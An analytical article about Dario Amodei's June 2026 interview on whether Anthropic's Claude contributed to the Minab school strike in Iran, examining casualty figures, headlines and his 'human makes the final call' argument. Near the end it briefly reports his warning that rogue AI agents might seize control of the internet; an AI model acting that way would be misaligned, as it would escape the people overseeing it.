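# Dario Amodei's June 2026 remarks on AI targeting and the Minab school strike

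## Background: the strike, the company and the interview

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The attack, called the Minab strike below, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence suggests that the missiles were American, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. On 10 June, Bloomberg published an interview in which Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether the company's model Claude had played a part in the strike. Amodei said that he did not know, and defended the military's use of Claude by saying that a human makes the final decision. A clip of his answer spread quickly online, where people criticised both his manner and his argument.

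### The strike

Saturday is a school day in Iran, and hundreds of pupils were probably in the building when the war began. In July, the Associated Press reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. When staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began calling parents to pick up their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. Many families were still on their way when the missiles hit the school.

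Officials put the strike at 10:45, which is probably too early. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) traces that time to the provincial governor, and the only firm limit it adds is a satellite image from 10:23 showing the school intact. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths in war, collected accounts from witnesses who remember a later time. A teacher standing in the yard put the strike at about 11:16. One mother said that the school rang her at 11:08 and that her husband got there at 11:20, just as a missile struck. He died with their daughter. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three.

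The school stood beside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, and had once been part of it. In satellite images from October 2016, Amnesty International found new walls between the school and the compound, and three separate gates for the school. In later images it found playground markings and people at the entrances. It measured about 74 metres from the school to the nearest building that the attackers hit inside the compound. The AP account in The Philadelphia Inquirer places the school within the same walled compound as the base but also reports that a fence had divided the two for years, so the accounts differ mostly in wording. Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from poorer local families, many of them from the Baluch minority.

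US officials have told reporters that the military mistook the school for part of the base because its information was outdated. In public, the government has conceded much less. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Around the start of July, President Trump was still saying that he did not think the United States had carried out the strike.

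### How many people died

Almost every figure in circulation goes back to an Iranian official, and Iranian officials changed theirs. Outsiders had little means of checking. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so that Human Rights Watch (2026), for example, worked from satellite images, official statements and 18 videos and photographs of the aftermath and the funerals. These are the counts that matter:

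| Who gave the figure | When (2026) | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency | 3 March | 150, by addition | 120 |
| Iranian authorities, the standing official toll | early March | 168 | no settled figure |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN | March | at least 175 | "most of them" |
| Ebrahim Taheri, prosecutor of Minab County | 9 April | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | July to October | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
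| UN fact-finding mission on Iran | September | at least 156 | "mostly children" |

The prosecutor's toll of 156 deserves more weight than the 168 it replaced, because Taheri gave it after DNA tests and most of the burials, and he broke it down: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. The blasts had left many bodies in pieces. A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 percent could not be identified at first, which may well explain some of the overcount. But 168 had become a symbol by then. Iran's footballers wore the number on their jackets when they arrived for the World Cup, and the government's negotiators called their team "Minab 168". Iran's state-run Press TV was still using it in November, in *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026).

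Airwars did the most to test the official list. It searched news reports and social media for each victim by name, and linked siblings to one another and children to parents who had died with them. It adds a name that comes from a government official to its minimum count only when an independent source supports it. By July it had 157 names, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, though one paragraph of its record still gives the earlier figures of 152 dead and 117 children. The best official and independent counts therefore differ by only one death in total and by three children, even though no outside investigator could visit the site.

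Amnesty International is sometimes credited with a death count that it did not make, at least in its March paper. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) cites it for at least 120 children and more than 150 people in all. In the March paper, Amnesty repeated the official toll of 168 and Mizan's breakdown, and said that it could not corroborate the number of dead. It also repeated an error in Mizan's announcement, which gave a total of 110 schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which add up to 120.

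Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* attributes the figure of 175, one of the highest, to Iran's ambassador to the UN. It appeared early in the American press, for instance in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) on 11 March, while Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 that same week. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports 178 as the UN mission's combined total for Minab and Lamerd, a town where a US strike on the same day hit a sports complex and homes. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) gives 156 for Minab and 22 for Lamerd. A CNN report carried by KEYT quotes Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, which looks like a mix-up between the total and the number of children.

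### Boys and girls

Most of the children killed were boys. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, but many headlines about the interview describe the children as schoolgirls. Paul (2026), in *Amodei smiles awkwardly, says Claude use in strike that killed 120 girls*, wrote of 156 dead including "120 schoolgirls". IBTimes UK used the same word in its headline, *Anthropic CEO Sparks Outrage After Smiling Through Question on Schoolgirls Killed* (2026).

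The mistake of calling the place a girls' school began in Iran. Officials and state media described it that way from the first hours until the funerals, as Eikdar (2026) pointed out in the first week in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?* Others repeated the description, and on 4 March even the UN mission said that most of the victims appeared to be schoolgirls aged seven to 12 (TimesLIVE, 2026). Eikdar found the boys among the dead hard to explain, since Iran separates the sexes at school. The building housed both, with boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, and each had its own yard and principal.

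Officials also published conflicting breakdowns of the children by sex. On 3 March, the day Mizan announced 66 boys and 54 girls, a newspaper printed a handwritten list from the governor of Minab with 44 boys and 76 girls. Both add up to 120, as the prosecutor's later figures do, so officials had settled on the number of children well before they had the split between boys and girls right. The April breakdown is the most reliable because it came after the forensic work. It also fits the list of names that Airwars published, in which boys' names outnumber girls' by roughly three to two.

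### The company, the model and the military software

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is one of the largest AI companies. Dario Amodei founded it with his sister Daniela and five others after leaving its rival OpenAI, and the siblings lead it, as McDowell (2026) of Stanford's business school notes. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune reported that the risks it listed for investors included its feud with the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation.

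Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and analyse documents. Anthropic sells mostly to firms and programmers, but also to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a $200 million contract, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026). Amodei has said that Anthropic was the first AI company to serve the military on classified systems. Anthropic refuses two uses, which Amodei calls its red lines: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

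Palantir is an American company that makes software for combining and searching large amounts of data. Its main customers include armed forces and intelligence agencies. It built the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine intelligence, manage targets and plan strikes. The system grew out of Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon effort to use AI for military purposes. According to The Next Web, Palantir's contract for the system is worth $1.3 billion.

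US Central Command (CENTCOM) is the military headquarters that ran the campaign against Iran. Manson and Chang (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, that CENTCOM used the Maven Smart System, which included Claude and other AI tools, in the campaign to help generate "points of interest". A point of interest is a place or object that software flags for an analyst before anyone has approved it as a target. CENTCOM says its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. It also commissioned the military's inquiry into the Minab strike, so it was reviewing findings about its own error.

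None of this shows that Claude was involved in the decision to hit the school. Even IBTimes UK, whose headline was about outrage, reported that no public evidence proves Claude directly selected the target.

### Timeline

According to a photograph caption in Egypt Independent, the interview took place at Anthropic's headquarters on 30 April, before it was published. When Amodei spoke, the press had reported the military's preliminary finding that the US was responsible for the strike, but the fuller accounts of July and September did not yet exist.

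- Late February 2026: Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over the red lines, and Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the strike itself. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars or discourages military contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued.
- 28 February: The war began, and missiles hit the school in Minab.
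- 11 March: The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible.
- April: The inquiry's findings went to CENTCOM, which then looked further, an official told CNN in the report that KEYT carried.
- 30 April: Chang interviewed Amodei.
- 10 June: Bloomberg published its article on the answer, together with a 47-minute programme, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026).
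- 11 to 17 June: The clip spread, and the criticism with it. Bloomberg's own description of the clip, which Modern Ghana's *Dario Amodei Addresses Reports of Claude’s Role in US Military Strikes* (2026) reproduced, also spoke of a girls' school. On 17 June Bloomberg released a longer cut of 70 minutes, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).
- 25 June: Amnesty International USA accused Amodei of shifting the blame to the military.
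- July: AP published its reconstruction. CNN reported that the military had ignored warnings about old target information, a story taken up in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. On 13 July members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
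- 17 September: The UN mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was behind the strikes on Minab and Lamerd and that they were war crimes, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).
- Later in September: Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarised a Bloomberg investigation of the Pentagon's unreleased review. Officials involved in the review had named overreliance on AI as one cause among several.
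- 6 December: Iranian state television reported that someone had filed a lawsuit over the strike, in Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026).

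## What Amodei said in the interview

*Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* had more than a million views on YouTube by 13 June. The military questions take up about seven of its 47 minutes, and the Minab strike takes up two. Most of the rest is about how Amodei and his sister built the company, what AI may do to jobs, and Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back because it was so good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg's description of the programme mentions the "battles with the Pentagon" but not the school.

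There are two machine-made transcripts of the broadcast, and where they differ, the one made from Bloomberg's upload is the better guide. It keeps all the hesitations and repetitions, but it garbles some words and does not label the speakers. The other transcript is from Moconomy's *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a copy of the programme on another YouTube channel. It labels the speakers and has tidier sentences, but it omits Amodei's judgement that military use of the models is "good on net" and his description of the strike as "a really terrible thing to happen". *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026), an account of the interview published on the day of the broadcast, also includes the phrase about the strike.

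### The anti-war student and the Pentagon

Chang began with Amodei's past. According to the narration, Amodei had a reputation as a second-year physics student at the California Institute of Technology for being an anti-war advocate who thought that scientists should not sit in ivory towers. Chang asked how that fit with running one of the first AI companies to sign up for the classified networks that the United States uses to fight wars.

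He answered that the world changes, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. He saw a group of authoritarian states growing more aggressive and thought that "we need to defend ourselves". He added that he might not agree with every policy of either administration, but that Anthropic had generally been supportive. He did not say whether he still held any of his student views.

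Both examples he chose were about resisting an invasion, but the military's use of Claude is broader. In a public statement about the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The questions about targeting that followed were about a use close to operational planning.

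Chang next raised Palantir, Anthropic's partner since 2024. She mentioned its work for police departments, for the immigration enforcement agency ICE and in Gaza, and asked whether Claude was involved in surveillance in other ways. Amodei said firmly that Anthropic did not work with ICE or the border agency CBP, through Palantir or anyone else. He was less sure about Gaza, saying only that he did not believe Anthropic worked there. He said Anthropic was "very careful about scoping our engagements to things that we believe in".

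Amodei's claim that Anthropic scopes its engagements implies that the company knows roughly what they are and sometimes declines work because of its purpose. A few minutes later, he said that Anthropic did not know how the military had used its models, and that choosing between operations was not the company's business. These positions are compatible if Anthropic chooses its customers and contracts but not what a customer does on a given day. Amodei did not draw that distinction, and Chang did not ask him to.

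The programme then covered the quarrel with the Pentagon. The narrator mentioned reports that US forces had used Claude in the operation to seize Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, some weeks before relations broke down. Chang asked Amodei whether he minded being called an "ideological lunatic", and he replied that he had been called worse. When she asked what winning the fight would look like, he said it was a debate rather than a fight, about how the government should use a new technology. He wanted to set a precedent about which uses were good, "which frankly is most of them", and which were worrying.

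Less than two minutes before Chang brought up the school, Amodei argued for the red lines by saying of AI, "We don't understand the ways in which it's reliable or unreliable." That argument applies equally to uses that the red lines permit, including a model that helps people find targets.

### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Chang then cited an unnamed US official. With the help of large language models, the official had said, the military had gone from being able to hit 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. This meant that Claude could help to kill more people more quickly, Chang said, and she asked whether he was comfortable with that. (Moconomy's transcript has the remark about killing inside the official's quotation. That is probably a slip of punctuation, since it reads as Chang's own conclusion.)

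The official's figure describes what the military could do, which is very different from what it did. CENTCOM's count averages about 340 targets a day up to 6 April, compared with 1,000 on the first day. Chang also did not say how anyone had calculated the language models' share of the increase. Amodei did not question the figure, though he could have on either ground.

He also changed the subject from killing to patriotism. He told her she was basically asking whether he believed in the country and wanted it to be more powerful on the world stage, and said he did. Then he said, "It's not up to me," because a company that provides a technology cannot tell the military which operations it may carry out. He said he might privately think a particular operation was a bad idea, "but we're not going to deny the technology", and that policy belonged to the military decision makers.

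This was a settled position. Amodei had told an investors' conference much the same while Anthropic was still negotiating with the Pentagon, according to a recording obtained by CBS News (*Anthropic CEO*). He said there that Anthropic had "never questioned specific military operations" and did not see itself as having an operational role.

Chang had asked about killing more people *more quickly*, but Amodei's answer did not address speed. An increase from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 could leave people much less time to check each one, and much of what Amodei said next depended on a person doing the checking.

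### The strike

Chang then cited Bloomberg's reporting that the military was using Claude for targeting in Iran. She mentioned the strike on the school, which she called a girls' school, and asked whether Claude had played a part in it.

His answer took about 70 seconds. He began, "We don't know exactly how, you know, these models were used." He said that mistakes in war were terrible and that this was a terrible thing to happen. Turning to the dispute with the Pentagon, he said Anthropic had been willing to risk its future to limit how people used its models, and that Chang was describing "a use case that doesn't even violate our red lines". He worried that there would be "100 times as much", presumably meaning harm, though he did not say so, from uses that did violate them.

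Returning to the military, he said he thought its use of the models was appropriate overall. He said its decision makers got things terribly wrong even when conditions were good, "and I don't know if we're in the best of times". That aside, which is also missing from Moconomy's transcript, was the closest he came to criticising the people running the war. He then gave the defence that Bloomberg later put in its caption for the clip: Claude assists, but a human makes the final call, and "a human made that final call, not Claude". He asked Chang to imagine another company's model making the decision without a human ever seeing it, which he said was what Anthropic had been fighting against.

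Much of his answer to a question about a real strike was therefore about a kind of weapon that nobody had accused the military of using at Minab. He probably used "even" to mean that if things can go this badly within the rules, they could go far worse outside them. But the word also makes it easy to hear the sentence as saying that the deaths mattered less than the company's own cause, and many of his critics interpreted it uncharitably.

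### The school's website

Chang followed up by saying that the school had a website anyone could have found with a Google search. Chang asked whether Claude should have spotted it, and whether this pointed to a scarier problem of people using technology as a shortcut in war.

Amodei answered neither question. He said, "The principle that was obeyed here is a human makes the final decision," and repeated that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. He said that if this did not illustrate why the principle was so important, he did not know what did. The reply took 15 seconds, and Chang moved on.

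Amodei could have answered that nobody had shown that anyone asked Claude about that building, or that classified networks are usually cut off from the public internet, so a model running on one could not search online for a school. Or he could have conceded that if software helps bring a building to an analyst's attention, it is fair to ask whether it should also look for signs that the building is a school.

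His reply is hard to follow as an argument. If a human approved the strike, then people followed the principle at Minab and the children still died. The case can still show why the principle is important if a machine acting alone would make such mistakes more often, or if what matters is having a person to hold responsible afterwards. These two arguments need different evidence, and Amodei did not say which he was making.

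### A third world war

The last military question was whether AI warfare was more likely to stop or to cause a third world war between the United States and China. Amodei said that on balance it was more likely to stop one, but that it could be more likely to cause one if there were no limits on its use. He brought up *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film about a doomsday device that goes off automatically. He argued that conflicts happen when two sides misunderstand each other, and that without proper oversight AI makes such accidents more likely.

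Amodei chose an example for the hopeful half of his answer that was, in his words, "not even warfare". He imagined AI helping the United States predict an invasion of Taiwan or a new movement in Ukraine, and said that adversaries would hesitate to act if they knew the Americans could see everything they were doing.

This may be a good argument for using AI in intelligence, but it offers little support for the use Chang had been asking about. Detecting a coming invasion is a different ability from hitting 5,000 targets a day, and only the second was in question at Minab. Amodei seems to have argued the point more broadly in the extended interview. According to a machine summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that making the military more effective deters aggression and does not in itself cause wars.

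### Four versions

Bloomberg published the interview in four forms within about a week, and people who argued about it had not necessarily seen the same one.

Manson and Chang's written report of 10 June has the most detail about the military. It is the source of the detail about "points of interest", which gives some idea of how Claude might have entered the process. Its headline is about what Amodei did not know. Stan quotes remarks by him that are not in the broadcast, including one that begins "We don't have access to", which sounds like a reason for not knowing. She also quotes him as speaking of "the principle that we have established", whereas in the broadcast he speaks of the principle "that was obeyed here". He may well have said both in a long conversation, but only the broadcast version claims that people followed the principle that morning in Minab.

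Stan's article also paraphrases Amodei too strongly. It states in its summary line that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. Amodei had spoken of the red lines, which are narrower than the policies, and in the broadcast he did not explicitly say that the human decision was the reason the use didn't cross them.

The short clip's caption differed most from Chang's question, which was whether Claude played a role. In the caption, which Modern Ghana reproduced on 12 June, Bloomberg wrote that Amodei was addressing reports of the military using Claude in the war, "including during a strike in Iran that destroyed a girls' school". This reads as though there were already reports that Claude had played a role. The caption includes his concession about terrible mistakes and his line about the human making the final call, but omits the red lines and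 the first thing he said, which was that Anthropic did not know.

The extended interview came out on 17 June. Its military part lasts more than eleven and a half minutes, according to the chapter list from Bloomberg Originals (2026), compared with seven in the broadcast. In a partial transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the figure of 5,000 targets comes at 41:47 and the question about world war ends at 46:53. The "AI warfare" chapter starts at 43:29, which leaves room before the question about world war for a longer exchange about Iran than the two minutes in the broadcast. But neither the chapter titles nor the machine summary mentions the school. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese version billed as the full text, opens with a summary that reduces the military part to the principle of keeping a human in the loop and holding to the two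 red lines, and omits the school strike that had put that principle in doubt.

Only the video shows Amodei's manner, including his smile, which was a large part of what people objected to. The longer cut is probably the fairer one to judge him by, because Bloomberg trimmed less of it. Neither cut can show what happened in the targeting process, because Amodei had not witnessed the events and, by his own account, did not know much about them.

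### Six claims

His answers come down to six claims:

1. Anthropic does not know how the military used its models in the strike. Amodei is a good witness to this one, since it concerns his own company. Whether Anthropic could have found out is another matter.
2. The strike was a terrible mistake. He treated it as an error by military decision makers and not as a deliberate attack, and he offered no information of his own.
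3. The use of Claude that Chang described did not violate Anthropic's red lines.
4. A human made the final call, and Claude did not.
5. Military use of the models is good on balance and deters aggression. The broadcast supports the part about deterrence with one example, from intelligence work.
6. A supplier should not choose between military operations. This is a moral and political claim, so facts about Minab can bear on it but cannot settle it.

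Claims 3 and 4 are hard to reconcile with claim 1. If Anthropic does not know how the military used Claude, it cannot know that the use stayed within the red lines, or that a person made the decision in this case. The most charitable reading is that Amodei was reasoning from the general arrangement. Bloomberg had described Claude's role in the Maven Smart System as assisting, and people were supposed to approve the strikes, so presumably they approved this one. That inference is reasonable and may well be correct, but he stated it as fact, and his statement adds very little to the evidence for it.

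## The criticism and the replies to it

Bloomberg's headline on 10 June was that Amodei did not know. Manson and Chang's article treated this as part of a wider problem, in which AI executives sell tools to the military and then know little about how it uses them. The Next Web ran much the same headline that day and ended its article with a list of objections to his reasoning. Neither article mentions the smile that was in headlines within a week.

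### How the story spread

Many people suspected AI long before the interview. Channel 4 News' newsletter *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* said that many had blamed AI "without evidence" when the strike took place, but it treated the question of AI's role as legitimate because the Pentagon did have Claude in its systems. Some commentators soon presented AI's involvement as fact. The summary of a CalMatters guest column, *Children are in the crosshairs of artificial intelligence. Who will we blame?* (2026), published on 24 April, says that the US military used AI in the bombing of the school. When Chang interviewed Amodei six days later, part of the interview's eventual audience already believed that AI had been involved, and Amodei had had weeks to consider how he would answer a question about it.

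A clip of his answer passed a million views on X within days of the broadcast. On 13 June, Paul wrote a short summary for the news app Inshorts, based on a report from NDTV Profit, and led with the words "smiles awkwardly". The IBTimes UK article of 17 June focused on the reaction, opening with a discussion that had "erupted online".

The IBTimes UK headline described Amodei smiling through a question about a strike "Linked to AI Targeting". The reporter, Crisnel Longino, was much more careful in the article itself. She wrote of allegations that AI "may have been involved" in identifying targets connected to the strike, and conceded that no public evidence proved that Claude had directly selected the target. But her concession leaves most of the realistic possibilities open, because software can help put a building on a strike list without selecting it, for example by flagging it to an analyst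 or summarising an old file about it.

The remarks were still circulating in July, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its twice-yearly grades for AI companies. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reported that Anthropic again came first, leading in five of six areas, but that the panel of seven experts singled it out for "questionable military engagements". These included the reported link to Minab, which Krishan traced to a Washington Post story from early March. Because the institute ranked Anthropic first, its criticism is hard to attribute to hostility. One of its staff, Hamza Chaudhry, had already warned in Bloomberg's original article that human approval could become a "rubber stamp" as targeting sped up.

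None of this shows what the public thought. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can add several. The count includes people who scrolled past, agreed with Amodei or came back to argue. Adding the full programme's YouTube views to the clip's would be meaningless, because so little of the programme is about the strike.

Sentiment scores come from software that sorts posts into positive and negative. A post that calls the bombing an atrocity will probably score as negative whether its author blames Amodei, the Pentagon or nobody in particular. People also choose whether to post about a clip, and angry people post more. Finding out what the public thought would require a poll of a representative sample, and nobody seems to have conducted one.

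### What the headlines claimed

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published the most misleading version. Its English report survives in a repost, Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, and its Spanish report, *Anthropic, sobre el uso de su IA en el ataque a escuela* (2026), has a similar headline. Both present the use of AI in the strike as a fact and Amodei as defending it. The table compares the main headlines with the broadcast transcript and, where a headline is not about Amodei's words, with the text beneath it.

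| Source | Date (2026) | Claim in the headline | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manson and Chang | 10 June | Amodei doesn't know if the military used Claude in the strike | Fair. He said he did not know "what role" Claude had |
| Paul | 13 June | He says Claude's use in the strike doesn't violate red lines | Assumes that the military used Claude in this strike, which he did not confirm |
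| Iran Herald, from RT | 14 June | He says the use of AI for the bombing doesn't violate red lines | Makes the same assumption about AI in general |
| IBTimes UK | 17 June | The strike is "linked to AI targeting" | Stronger than the text |
| Krishan | 9 July | Anthropic is "reportedly linked" to the strike | Accurate as worded, since there were such reports |

RT's report also cut his answer in a way that changed its tone. It used an ellipsis to join "We don't know exactly how these models were used" to the remark about red lines. In the broadcast, about half a minute passes from the first remark to the end of the second, and between them he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen". Without those words, he seems to go straight from saying what he didn't know to discussing red lines. RT then reported that the school was targeted because of outdated data in Palantir's software,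 "which incorporates Anthropic's Claude AI". Each half of that sentence matched press reports, but combining the two suggests that Claude had processed the data about the school, which neither half establishes.

Amodei's wording contributed to the mistake. "Use case" is software jargon for a type of use, and he probably meant that helping people find targets is one that Anthropic allows. But Chang had just asked about a particular strike, and a listener who doesn't work in software could easily hear "what you're talking about is a use case" as a reference to that strike. Even Manson and Chang wrote of "the use case in this instance". Amodei also said, "What we've seen here is Claude assists," which sounds rather like a confirmation if "here" means Minab and like a general description if it means the war. He never cleared this up. The fairest summary is that he neither confirmed nor denied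 that Claude had a role, but at times talked as though it had.

Loose headlines can last longer than the news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of harm caused by AI. Its entry on the strike, *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*, relies on an AI-written summary of press coverage. The software classified the strike as an "incident" because children had died and Claude had "reportedly" been involved, though the entry lists how Claude was used as uncertain. The page carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the official views of the OECD. Anyone who later cites the OECD as having found Claude implicated will be citing an AI-written summary of articles like the ones in the table.

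### The smile

Many of the people who shared the clip objected mainly to Amodei smiling while he answered a question about dead children. They argued that, whatever he felt, the families of the dead could watch the same clip, and the head of a company whose product might have been involved owed them a serious expression. In their view, he had given many interviews and could hardly have been surprised by the subject.

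Lulu Cheng Meservey, who advises technology founders on how to speak in public, made a more careful version of the complaint. She saw the smile as a habit of his and argued that it undercuts what he says. Her criticism of how he communicates also counts against the belief that he found the question funny, because a man who smiles when he talks about almost anything reveals little by smiling at this question.

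The accounts disagree on when Amodei smiled. The IBTimes UK headline has him smiling through Chang's question. Paul has him smiling as he delivers the line about red lines, which would be worse, since it could look like satisfaction with the company's rules. Transcripts cannot settle this. His answer is full of false starts and "you know", but he talks the same way about his childhood interest in maths in the broadcast, so neither the stumbling nor the smile is good evidence of whether he was distressed or indifferent.

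People who defended him had a decent case. In the answer itself, he called the strike, and mistakes in war generally, "terrible". In the longer interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he had told Chang that people under great pressure should respond to danger as a surgeon or a military officer would, rationally and with "a basic sense of calm". Someone who believes this may try to sound calm when he talks about awful things. But that belief explains an even tone better than it explains a smile, and a surgeon talking to a bereaved family would normally try to look sorry.

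Elsewhere in the broadcast, while defending his warnings about job losses, Amodei said that he detested social media and that people passed around three-second extracts of what he had said. In this case the fuller version helps him a little, because it restores his remark that the strike was terrible. But the transcript also supports a better objection than the one about his smile, which depends on reading his face. He spoke about the strike for a couple of sentences, then said much more about what Anthropic had risked, what it had refused and what it was fighting against. He did not mention the children or their families. Nor did he promise to find out what Claude had done, which would have been natural after admitting that he did not know.

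### Whether he could know that a human decided

The Next Web published the most serious objection to Amodei's reasoning on the day the interview came out. Amodei had said that the principle of a human final decision "was obeyed" at Minab, but also that he did not know what role Claude had played. The Next Web found these statements hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how the military used the model "cannot know whether the principle was obeyed".

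This conclusion does not follow, because who approved a strike is a separate question from what software contributed beforehand. The maker of an autopilot may not know whether the crew switched it on during a particular flight and still be certain that a pilot was on board.

Amodei had reasonable grounds for a similar inference. The Next Web itself reported that several investigations had concluded the weapon was probably a Tomahawk. A crew fires this cruise missile from a ship or submarine at a location planned in advance, on orders that come down a chain of command. Claude reportedly helped generate points of interest and support decisions in the Maven Smart System, well before any launch order. The strike could have happened without a human decision only if the military had let software order the launch directly, and no one has accused it of that.

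He could also cite Anthropic's statement about its dispute with the Pentagon, which said that their contracts had never included fully autonomous weapons. This is weaker support than the launch procedure, because contract terms don't show what the customer actually did, and the strike came just after relations had collapsed over this restriction. Still, a launch without human approval would have been a breach of contract as well as a drastic change in military practice.

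The transcript suggests that this is how he was thinking, since he moved from the general rule to Minab with the word "so": "So a human made that final call, not Claude." Manson and Chang's written version of his other remark reads "I think the principle that was obeyed here", while the broadcast transcript lacks the "I think". The Next Web quoted the written sentence in full but ignored the "I think" in its objection. With those words, he was offering a belief, which needs less support than a claim to know. But the sentence beginning with "so" has no such hedge, and in it he overstated what he knew.

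The inference makes it close to certain that some person gave an order that led to the launch, but it leaves open whether anyone made a decision about the school. An officer might have studied recent images of the building and judged it to be part of the naval compound, or might have approved a long list of targets, trusting that somebody else had checked each one. Both possibilities are consistent with Amodei's words and with everything he could have known about launch procedure. The second is plausible, given that US forces hit 1,000 targets that day.

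The inference also doesn't establish where the mistake came from. Whoever approved the strike presumably believed the building was military. That belief could have come from an old entry in the target database, an analyst, something Claude or another program produced, or several of these. Amodei could not have ruled out Claude's contribution without the knowledge he said he lacked.

If "a human decided" means only that someone gave the order, The Next Web was wrong to say that Amodei could not know whether that happened. But in that sense the principle is not very reassuring, because people ordered mistaken air strikes long before language models existed. If the principle means that a person properly judged the target, The Next Web was right, and Amodei had no basis for saying that anyone had followed it. He could have avoided the problem by saying that, as far as he understood, a person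 approves every strike, but that he did not know how well anyone had checked this one.

The Next Web had two further complaints. The first was that fast targeting may reduce human review to a formality, which has to be judged on evidence from people who check machines' work. The second was that Anthropic's position is "structurally contradictory", because it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons while Claude was part of the platform used to hit 13,000 targets. But a company can consistently object to weapons that choose their own targets and accept software that helps people choose them, though Anthropic may still have drawn the line in the wrong place. The Next Web also called Claude "part of the system that produced" the strike, just after conceding that nobody knew whether Claude had contributed to it. The article shows that the military used the Maven Smart System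 in the campaign, but not that the school became a target through it.

On 25 June, Amnesty International USA accused Amodei of shifting the blame to the military. Even if all his factual claims were true, that criticism could still be right, depending on what a supplier owes the victims.

### Later statements

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have said anything more in public about the strike. The extended interview of 17 June is a longer edit of the 30 April recording, so his last known comments on Minab date from April.

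Amodei was still speaking publicly about AI in September. On 12 September he published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and warning that rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within half a year, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day CBS published *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, his interview with Jo Ling Kent for *Sunday Morning*. CBS's summaries of the essay and the interview focus on the pace and dangers of AI, and neither mentions Minab. The interview is easy to confuse with one Kent conducted in February, which CBS published as *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That interview was about the Pentagon dispute and took place the day before the strike, so he could not have been commenting on the school.

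For the autumn, *The making of Anthropic*, an online index of Amodei's public appearances, lists a speech to the UN Security Council, a White House event, a conversation with the banker Jamie Dimon and several appearances around the company's stock market debut on 19 November. The entry for an interview with Amodei and his sister mentions the red lines with the Pentagon, but none of the summaries mentions the strike. At the UN he described two main kinds of risk: people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, and people losing control of it. If Claude did contribute to the error at Minab, the case would fit neither very well, since an authorised customer would have been using it for a purpose that Anthropic allows.

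Anthropic may have had ordinary reasons for its silence. It was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and preparing to sell shares, and lawyers tend to discourage comment in either situation. Some of what it might have learned could also be classified. But the company had an obvious reason to return to the subject in September, when officials in the Pentagon's review were reported to have blamed overreliance on AI, among other causes. Anthropic has apparently never said publicly whether it asked the Pentagon or Palantir after the interview what Claude had done.

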